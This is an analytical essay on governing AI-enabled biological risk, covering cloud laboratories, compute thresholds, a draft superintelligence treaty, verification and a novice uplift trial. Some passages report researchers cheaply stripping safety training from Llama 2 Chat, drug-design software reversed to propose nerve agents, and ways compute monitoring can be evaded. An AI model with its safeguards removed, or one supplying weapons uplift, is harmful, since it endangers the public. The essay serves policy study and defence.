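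A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent it for production to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, with extensive protocols and samples. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the plant's staff could not produce the weapon until a team of its designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the plant then took three more years, for a total of five, and the result differed from the original. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that a militarily useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

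Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in Tokyo, also tried to make an anthrax weapon. According to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), it failed partly because its biologist, Seiichi Endo, could not carry out a crucial laboratory step even though he had the relevant protocols. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, emphasises organisation, finding that the way people divided, managed and shared the work shaped the Soviet, South African and Aum programmes. Secrecy, which every group that breaks the law needs, made matters worse because it restricts how knowledge spreads.

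This is good evidence that a recipe and a budget are not enough. It is less clear how far it applies to the people Bostrom worries about. At Stepnogorsk, missing knowledge delayed the Soviet weapon by some years but did not prevent it. Military programmes also needed bulk production, storage and a means of delivery, and a disease that spreads from person to person might need less of all three. These programmes also all relied on people to do the laboratory work.

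### Which skills a robot can take over

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* describes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory of using a pipette. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of tricks that could be written down but haven't been, such as a small change that everyone in a laboratory makes to the official procedure. "Communal" knowledge arises where several specialities meet. According to the paper, AI assistants are likely to lower the weak and communal barriers but leave the somatic barrier largely in place, since an assistant can only give advice. Robots do the pipetting in a cloud laboratory, so connecting a language model to one would seem to cover all three.

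In practice, cloud laboratories suit procedures that a customer can express in an established set of operations, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* observes. Brockmann and colleagues point out that these laboratories still lack machines for some techniques. They also lack a person at the bench who notices early that something is going wrong. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of an experienced worker who catches the faint smell of a contaminated culture before anything looks wrong under a microscope.

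Robots also need explicit instructions for things a trained person does without being told. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in automated laboratories, gives the example of "maintain sterile technique", which someone has to turn into separate commands for cleaning surfaces, managing airflow and handling tools. In a cloud laboratory, the provider's engineers do much of this work, so the customer relies on the skill of people who can ask what the experiment is for.

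At present, cloud lab staff do ask customers about their work. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about March 2026, explains that each provider uses its own software and that setting up a procedure takes a lot of consultation, so anyone hoping to make a pathogen would face "some awkward conversations". The author, a biologist, also thinks that many of the worrying procedures are too specialised for machines that are best at running the same thing thousands of times. However, this protection is a side effect of immature technology. Ginkgo's agent already handles the first conversation, and every improvement that makes the service easier for honest customers also gives staff fewer chances to become suspicious.

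Disagreement is sharper over tacit knowledge, the unwritten tricks of laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that AI systems can supply some kinds of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that AI instructions can contain critical errors that a novice cannot recognise. The Ginkgo experiment weakens that reply in one setting. GPT-5 could get thousands of recipes wrong because the instruments showed which ones worked, so nobody had to judge its advice beforehand. But this approach depends on a quick, automatic measure of success, and testing a plate of samples cannot show how a disease would behave in a human population.

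Communal knowledge is harder to assess. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes it as something a team has but no single member fully possesses, so it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Part of the trouble at Stepnogorsk was that a procedure developed in one place behaved differently in another, with other equipment and staff. Work that stays in one cloud laboratory avoids this problem because the same machines repeat the same recorded steps, but the problem returns when someone moves the process to another site for bulk production. No one has shown that robots can do the managing, which includes bringing specialists together at the right stages and keeping them working in secret, though a smaller team needs less management.

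None of this is a direct test. One randomised trial has measured how AI advice affects novices at an ordinary bench, but nobody seems to have run the same trial with robots doing the handling. So far, automation seems to replace trained hands for routine, repetitive work and to help much less with the rest of the work. In the five-step example, the robots raise the chance of success at some steps, mostly for people who already understand the others.

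### Screening customers and experiments

Proposed safeguards for cloud laboratories draw on the rules for DNA orders. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, called in 2024 for standard biosecurity measures across the industry. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* recommends that providers check who their customers are and examine the experiment as well as any DNA in it. It also recommends common standards, backed by legislation, so that a refused customer can't go to another provider.

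Checking the experiment itself is new, and it is useful because a dangerous project might contain no synthetic DNA and consist of steps that are individually harmless. *OmnyraCloud*, Mathew's hackathon prototype, uses a language model to read a whole procedure and rate its risk. This is worth trying, but a prototype gives little evidence of how many dangerous requests such software would miss. Emerald's platform, according to *Safe-SDL*, instead compares each command with a set of authorised experiments, so anything not on the list is forbidden. Such a rule would be intolerable for a whole society, since people could do only what an official had thought of in advance, but it is much less restrictive inside a cloud laboratory, where the machines can perform only a fixed range of operations anyway. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also proposes monitoring customers' behaviour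 over time and keeping full logs for auditors.

Nobody could review the Ginkgo project's 36,000 recipes one by one, but a reviewer could have covered nearly all of them at once by approving the protein and the list of ingredients. GPT-5 also proposed new ingredients during the project, and the reviewer would have needed to look again each time it did.

Customers who lie well are a harder problem. Brockmann and colleagues find few warning signs beyond requests for listed chemicals, germs or toxins, especially when the work aims at something new. They doubt that providers can reliably verify a claimed affiliation, and they expect checks to hinder an unaffiliated group more than a government, which can supply a real university affiliation. The chemical treaty's purpose rule has the same weakness, but a provider has better records than any chemical inspector because an automated laboratory logs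 every action and all the data. Investigators could therefore reconstruct an experiment months later, even if nobody understood it at the time.

No law in force in 2026 appears to specifically require cloud laboratories to screen their customers or experiments, though some providers have introduced checks voluntarily. American law requires any laboratory that holds certain listed pathogens to register with the government, whether people or robots do the work. The federal framework on DNA screening, now on hold, defines cloud laboratories, but it is about the supply of DNA. The Senate bill and the California law also regulate people who sell DNA or synthesis machines, so they would mostly not apply to a provider that only runs experiments.

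Export controls reach further, but unevenly. A customer may need a licence to send a listed germ or precursor to a laboratory abroad, and the provider may need one to send such material back. But an experiment that uses the provider's own stock and returns only data involves no shipment. Brockmann and colleagues explain that governments disagree about whether giving a foreign customer access to software over the internet counts as an export, and that early-stage results may be exempt as basic research. In many countries, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the exporter intended to break the rules, which is difficult when a machine did nearly everything.

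### A few facilities or thousands of benches

There are few cloud laboratories to regulate. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* names three main commercial services, Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo, and reports that a contract with Emerald starts above $250,000 a year. A 2025 RAND study counted 15 organisations worldwide, but the post's author thinks most of these run private platforms that outsiders can't use. Even 15 is far fewer than the number of nuclear sites the IAEA checks, and an enforcer could keep a permanent inspector at every cloud lab.

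How much inspecting experiments at automated labs would achieve depends on who needs the robots. A trained microbiologist can work at an ordinary bench, where inspectors at Emerald would never see the work. An untrained person who can succeed only with a machine has to use a lab that has one, and as long as a few companies own the machines, those companies are something like a bottleneck for this group. The enforcer would forbid almost nothing, but it would read the experiments of every honest customer, including drug companies with secrets to protect. The providers already see these experiments, so the enforcer would be the only new reader.

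Laboratory automation is spreading, however. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab* that the drug company Novo is buying an autonomous laboratory from Ginkgo for its own use. Strateos has been moving towards installing its software at its clients' sites. At the cheap end, a laboratory can buy a liquid-dispensing robot for about $16,000 and run it with free software.

| Where the work happens | Who handles the material | Who else sees the request |
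|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud laboratory | Robots and the provider's staff | The provider |
| Contract research company | The company's staff | The company |
| A drug company's own autonomous laboratory | Robots and employees | Colleagues, and perhaps the equipment maker |
| A small robot on an ordinary bench | The robot and its owner | Possibly nobody |

The small robots in the last row are the ones that would trouble an enforcer, though for now they are also the least capable. They work with a limited range of instruments, and their owners still need to know biology. If that changed, the enforcer would have to monitor laboratory robots wherever they were, and would face the same difficulty as a regulator of DNA printers that consist only of chemicals and instructions.

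Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather governments began with stronger export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention than with regulation of the new machines. She thinks inspections can be useful even if they catch no one. The threat of a visit could lead the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo programmes to stop work, move equipment or destroy stocks, and interruptions do particular damage when the material is alive. This partly answers the American complaint of 2001 that inspectors would not reliably find cheats. The threat would be less useful against a group that rents its laboratory by the hour, since the group would have nothing to move.

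The post's author worries more about contract research companies, whose human staff run experiments for clients. These companies already offer the skilled labour that robots are supposed to replace, and they can do specialised work that robots can't. A rule covering only robots would leave them as the obvious alternative, so the author would apply much the same checks to both.

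## General-purpose computing

Laboratory robots, DNA printers and the software that designs experiments for them run on ordinary computers. It is hard to stop these computers from running dangerous programs while otherwise leaving them alone. The science-fiction writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow explained why in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk to a hackers' congress in Berlin.

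Doctorow argued that lawmakers tend to treat computers like cars and programs like optional extras, when a computer is much more like a wheel. In his example, a legislator could ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without a phone is still a car. But if someone pointed out that bank robbers always escape on wheels and asked for a wheel that is useless to robbers, the legislator would refuse, because nobody knows how to make one. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones someone wants to forbid, either.

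Computability theory supports his claim, though he only alluded to it. To refuse harmful programs and nothing else, a machine would have to recognise them, and a programmer can write the same harmful program in endlessly many ways. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its results will have some particular property. A filter can catch known programs, much as screening software catches known DNA sequences, but it can't catch every program that does the same job without also blocking harmless ones.

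Doctorow's evidence came from copy protection. A film company encrypts a film so that only an approved player can open it. To enforce that one restriction, it must also stop customers from saving the unlocked copy, finding the key inside the player, sharing the film, and telling other people how they did it. Each fix requires control over something else. Sony ended up putting hidden software on six million music CDs that monitored customers' computers for attempts to copy the songs. Doctorow concluded that the closest anyone can come to a computer that won't run forbidden programs is "a computer with spyware".

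One way to block unwanted programs is to let a machine run only approved ones, as games consoles do. Emerald's cloud laboratory does the same with experiments. This is tolerable for a console because its owner can also buy an ordinary computer. If every computer worked this way, someone would have to approve every program. Doctorow admitted that some future programs would frighten even him, and he expected industries far more powerful than Hollywood to demand computers restricted in this way.

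However, his argument is about which programs a computer can run, not how much work it can do in a given time. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, can do nearly 2,000 trillion simple operations a second. At half that speed, one chip would need about 320 years to do 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest AI training runs of 2023. Finishing within a year would take hundreds of chips, which an inspector can count without reading the programs they run.

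### Counting chips instead of reading programs

An AI model learns during training, when computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to fit a huge body of data. Training requires data, algorithms, skilled people and large-scale computing, or "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate compute.

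They name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because a big training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the size used for GPT-4 existed in 2023. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy published data or algorithms. It is quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and inspectors can count them. Its supply chain is also concentrated, because TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

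Controls on these chips could also leave nearly all other computing alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They favour exempting consumer hardware and small-scale AI computing, so the controls would not affect Doctorow's laptop owner.

Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium. Both are hard to make and are used in an expensive process that can produce something safe or something dangerous. But a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied. A leaked bomb design is little use without the material, whereas once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, other people can run it without repeating the training. So compute is a bottleneck for making a powerful model for the first time and a much weaker one for using it afterwards.

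### The thresholds in force

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which rules apply. Lawmakers usually count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with decimal places. They use compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the FLOP fairly well before training a model, while nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

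| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk": the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later modifications | Published safety information and incident reports; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
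| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| President Biden's executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

These rules require developers to tell the authorities or the public what they are doing, but none forbids a training run for being too large. They also apply to few developers. By mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above the European threshold, far fewer than the 4,000 ordinary plants covered by the chemical treaty.

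The threshold in the biological row was a thousand times lower because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Sastry and colleagues say AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. They think compute rules suit risks from a few enormous general models, and that small specialised models need other measures. A regulator worried mainly about engineered plagues therefore can't rely on a single compute threshold.

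### A limit that has to keep falling

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose that the amount needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* every year. A threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and is meant to catch the same capability must then follow

threshold after *t* years = 10²⁵ / *g*ᵗ

If *g* is 3, the threshold after three years is 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³. If *g* is 6, it is 10²⁵ / 216, or about 4.6 × 10²². A legislature that keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ would by then miss every developer who reached the old capability with the newer methods.

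The usual estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction and found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. This makes *g*, the yearly factor, 2.8, which most people round to 3. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so *g* could be from 1.8 to 5.3.

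In December 2025 Ho and others published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts many tests on one scale so that old and new models can be compared. It gives higher estimates, which they consider broadly consistent with earlier work. The same month Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that fears AI will cause human extinction, suggested much faster progress. For models from 2023 to 2025, he estimated that the least computation needed to reach each level of ability fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how he averaged the results. He warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

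Ho's 2024 estimate covers only the main training run, while Scher's also reflects improvements in the training that follows. Scher's models may also have benefited from larger ones, because a developer can train a small model on a big model's answers without counting the big model's compute in the small model's total. If that explains much of the gap between the estimates, the compute needed would fall more slowly once an enforcer stopped anyone from training the big models. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about research, since developers need large amounts of compute to find out which new methods work.

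The table below shows the effect of each rate after three years. The last column gives the time that 16 H100 chips, running at half their top speed, would need to reach the lowered threshold. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Yearly factor (*g*) | Threshold after three years (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10²⁵ | 20 years |
| 1.8 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 years |
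| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²² | 34 days |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | Under 2 days |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | Under an hour |

The bottom rows are hard to believe because three more years at such rates would be extraordinary. But even at *g* = 3, a rule written for a handful of giant companies would have to cover a start-up or a university department with one expensive rack of machines. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho's team credited the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

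Hardware also gets cheaper. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, far beyond the means of any individual or university laboratory. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year (an assumed figure), the cost of the same capability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year when *g* is 3, and reaches about $1.4 million after three years. When *g* is 6, it reaches about $170,000. To keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands, an enforcer therefore has to control smaller and smaller users, and eventually the ordinary computers Doctorow wrote about.

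Whether an enforcer has to keep lowering the threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between reaching a particular level of ability and being at the frontier. Matching last year's best models gets cheaper, but building this year's gets more expensive, so the most capable models may stay with a few companies that regulators can find. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else's defences, the threshold can stay where it is or even rise. For example, a model that could find flaws in the software of 2024 may be harmless once programmers have fixed them. But if a model can explain how to make a pathogen for which there is no vaccine, it remains dangerous however many better models exist, and the threshold has to fall.

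### Counting by country

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department tried to limit compute worldwide by controlling where American AI chips could go. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, left 18 close allies almost unrestricted and kept the near-ban on sales to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. It capped total chip sales to all other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland.

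The general cap through 2027 was 790 million units of processing performance per country, or about 50,000 H100 chips at 15,824 units each. A customer could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without counting toward the country's cap, so the caps did not affect most universities and small firms. Data-centre companies that met security conditions could exceed the caps, but American companies with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

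The rule also controlled exports of model weights, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted weights that anyone could download, and any closed model weaker than the best of these. The control dealt with erosion by covering only the frontier and giving up on any capability that had become public. That made sense for a government trying to keep a lead over China, but not for an enforcer trying to prevent a catastrophe, which would worry about dangerous capabilities that anyone can obtain.

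The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to start. Officials said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the countries in the middle group. The caps were therefore never tested. Counting by country doesn't separate a Swiss hospital's data centre from a dangerous one, so the caps would have affected large purchases in well over 100 countries, few of which any government suspected of planning a catastrophe.

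### A draft treaty that reaches research

MIRI has published a fuller design, which comes closer to a narrow enforcer than anything governments have proposed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Its one purpose is to stop anyone from building an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They expect the halt to last decades, and they acknowledge that governments are not ready to accept it.

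| Training computation | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no notice |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must report in advance and use only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors on the site must agree |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, with the same possible exemptions |

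The top limit is a tenth of the European threshold and somewhat below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose it partly to allow for better algorithms.

Under a separate rule for chips, any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government has declared and inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until an official certified their destruction. Private companies could keep their data centres, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely.

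The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s running at a realistic speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared set could therefore do a little training unobserved, but a forbidden run would be impractical. Lilienthal's board used the same reasoning to separate safe nuclear plants from dangerous ones.

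Finding the clusters would be harder than defining them. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. So the treaty would depend on sales records, police work and informants to find clusters of 20 or 50 chips in universities, hospitals and small companies that have no interest in superintelligence.

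The draft also restricts research, which is the source of the erosion. If *g* stays at 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today comes within the 10²⁴ limit after about 4.2 years. If *g* is 6, this takes 2.6 years, and at Scher's figure of 60 it takes a little over one year. To keep the capability out of reach for 20 years, *g* would have to stay below about 1.26. Inspecting data centres cannot keep *g* that low. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable.

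They would therefore restrict research on better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which must stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden research. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

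Scher and colleagues call restrictions on AI research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend them on the grounds that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and that governments have restricted nuclear research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. But nuclear weapons design has few civilian uses, while a method that trains models with less computation helps nearly everyone who uses AI. Scher and colleagues also admit that their definition of AI may be broad enough to include spellcheckers.

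This treaty is the closest real proposal to step 5 of the argument against the narrow enforcer. It has a single purpose and most people would never notice its prohibitions, but it would stop part of a science and keep files on the people who practised it. Whether these research controls are needed depends heavily on how long the halt is meant to last. A ban on large runs alone might hold for a few years, but a halt lasting decades would need the research controls too.

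Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That argument is persuasive to someone who already thinks superintelligence is close. It gives less reason to trust a council that would at first have two members, each able to veto any decision of the technical staff.

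### What inspectors would learn

If governments agreed on a threshold, they would still have to check each other, which could be a problem even with equipment as conspicuous as a data centre. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would not limit training runs, only give each side warning of what the other is doing.

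A training cluster is visible because it needs thousands of chips, cooling and a lot of power. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they connect, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. From the answers, a rival could also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its weak points are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. In the terms of Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whom Daley draws on, compute is easier than a fermenter to distinguish from civilian technology, but it is still closely integrated with civilian industry.

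Daley argues that better technology doesn't remove the difficulty, because it also improves spying. An analyst could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures, power use and hiring records to infer when a laboratory will finish its next model. A government that fears this will release less. The other side then has more doubts and asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the agreement can present each remaining doubt as proof that the agreement can't be verified. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

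Daley proposes "filterability". The monitoring system should keep the answer to the compliance question separate from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore the secrets they come across. SecureDNA's encrypted screening does something similar for DNA orders. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but whether the approach would work against a hostile state "remains conjecture".

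MIRI's draft does badly by this standard. A developer in the monitored band would have to show officials all its training code and data and admit American and Chinese inspectors to its building. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away and would allow lighter access at military sites, but inspectors could still remember what they read. It also mentions methods that reveal less, such as connecting chips with cables too slow for training but fast enough to run finished models. Inspectors could check these cables without seeing any code. That would be a filterable test, but only as long as training needs faster connections than running a model does.

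A system that discovers a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides, as Daley puts it, information but not a warning. The IAEA can measure how much uranium a state has accumulated and estimate how long it needs to make a bomb. By contrast, a monitor of data centres would have to detect the run while it was under way, and at *g* = 6 a run that once took a large cluster three months could soon take the same cluster a few days.

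### What happens after training

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this and still think thresholds are worth having. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may delay a capability's spread but not prevent it. They would use the large models that regulators can see to build defences against the small ones they can't. Four years of delay could be enough to screen DNA orders properly or to repair vulnerable software. Bostrom makes the same case for temporary controls in biology, and both arguments depend on someone using the time. A delay helps much less against a danger with no known defence.

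The delay also depends on nobody modifying the finished models. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. The model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests. No threshold that governments have considered would have covered such a small computation.

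Other gains need no further training. A "reasoning" model produces a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and usually does better on hard problems when given more computing time. Daley concludes that training compute is reasonable to monitor for now but is "not, however, a permanent proxy". An enforcer could add up all the computation used to run a model, but that total mostly reflects how many customers the model has. A company answering millions of trivial questions might exceed a limit that a single dangerous user, running a model at length on one problem, would never approach.

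Lawmakers have covered part of the gap. California counts later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer if the extra training takes more than a third of the original computation. MIRI's draft caps further training at 10²³ FLOP, but it doesn't restrict better prompts or other methods that leave the weights unchanged. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above their main limit by mid-2025, and accepted that nobody could stop people from using the many whose weights had been published.

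They could accept this because they judged in August 2025 that existing models were not capable enough to do much harm by advancing AI research. They also warn that if someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model before a treaty exists, governments will have to control its use as well, which would be much more invasive. Their judgement of existing models soon became outdated. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software.

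Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject arms control for AI because it is a general-purpose capability that inspectors can't count the way they count missiles. One model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, they write, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They say that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) Their argument is right about how people use a finished model, and Doctorow makes the same point. It is less convincing about training, because the export controls they recommend instead, which would deny China advanced chips, rely on the same scarcity that makes it possible to count chips.

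## AI systems that help with research

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can help people do. Governments worry about models that could help someone make a weapon, but that help is hard to separate from ordinary scientific help. If a chemist asks why a reaction keeps failing, the useful answer (perhaps the solvent is damp) is the same whether she is making a painkiller or a nerve agent. A treaty that lists the nerve agent can't also list such general advice.

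In 2022 a small American firm, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, described how easily its drug-design software could be made to design poisons. The software normally marked down any molecule that was likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the staff reversed that preference, and in under six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including VX and other known nerve agents. Nobody made any of them, and turning a design into a weapon would take much more work. But an inspector who had examined the software a day earlier would have seen an ordinary tool for drug discovery.

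This is a practical example of Nielsen's claim that understanding is dual use. General language models are even harder to sort, because the same model discusses viruses, writes contracts and corrects homework. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab doesn't try to sort them. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has two jobs, to speed up medical research with AI and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and that it has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

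If models can't be sorted by kind, an enforcer might still measure how much harm they make possible. The usual measure is *uplift*, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of uplift in a real laboratory. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit. They recruited 153 people, mainly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory working on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA.

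The middle three tasks are the core of reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a protein that glows green. Adeno-associated virus isn't known to cause disease, and gene therapists use it to deliver genes to patients.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that had the internet without AI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off, so the models may have given more help than the public would have got. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The judges didn't know which group had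 produced each sample.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Researchers' assumption for the core tasks when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome, which chance could easily explain. The models seem to have helped somewhat with growing cells, where people who used them succeeded about six days earlier. Their users also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but finished the whole sequence no more often.

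Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' ability. They did this after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison. On a typical task of this kind, people with language models were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the language models helped at all was 85.5 per cent.

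Modest gains on each task could multiply into a large gain over a whole project. If the AI models made success 1.42 times as likely at each of five independent steps, the whole project would be 5.8 times as likely to succeed. But the trial suggests a smaller combined gain. The same statistical model estimates that completing all three core tasks became 1.32 times as likely, whereas three independent gains of 1.42 would give 2.9. Many of the same people probably succeeded at more than one task.

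Given the success rates it found, the trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of doing so, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic effect than against any effect at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

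### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some readers took the result as proof that the need for tacit knowledge protects against novices. The participants gave some support for this, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a video can show what healthy cells look like better than a paragraph can. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, also blamed the models' advice. He said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

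Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two explanations by re-examining participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. They did this work for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, with researchers from RAND. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them. In the trial, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials were recorded as having chosen correctly, but many had asked for extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

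More than half of those 60 people therefore failed at a step that needed no manual skill and where a better model could have given them correct advice. The 41 per cent may overstate the ability of novices in general, because people who chose well on paper were perhaps also more careful workers. Still, it weakens the idea that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. These findings partly confirm Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices can't recognise critical errors in AI instructions, but the warning is a poor basis for long-term safety because the errors are becoming rarer.

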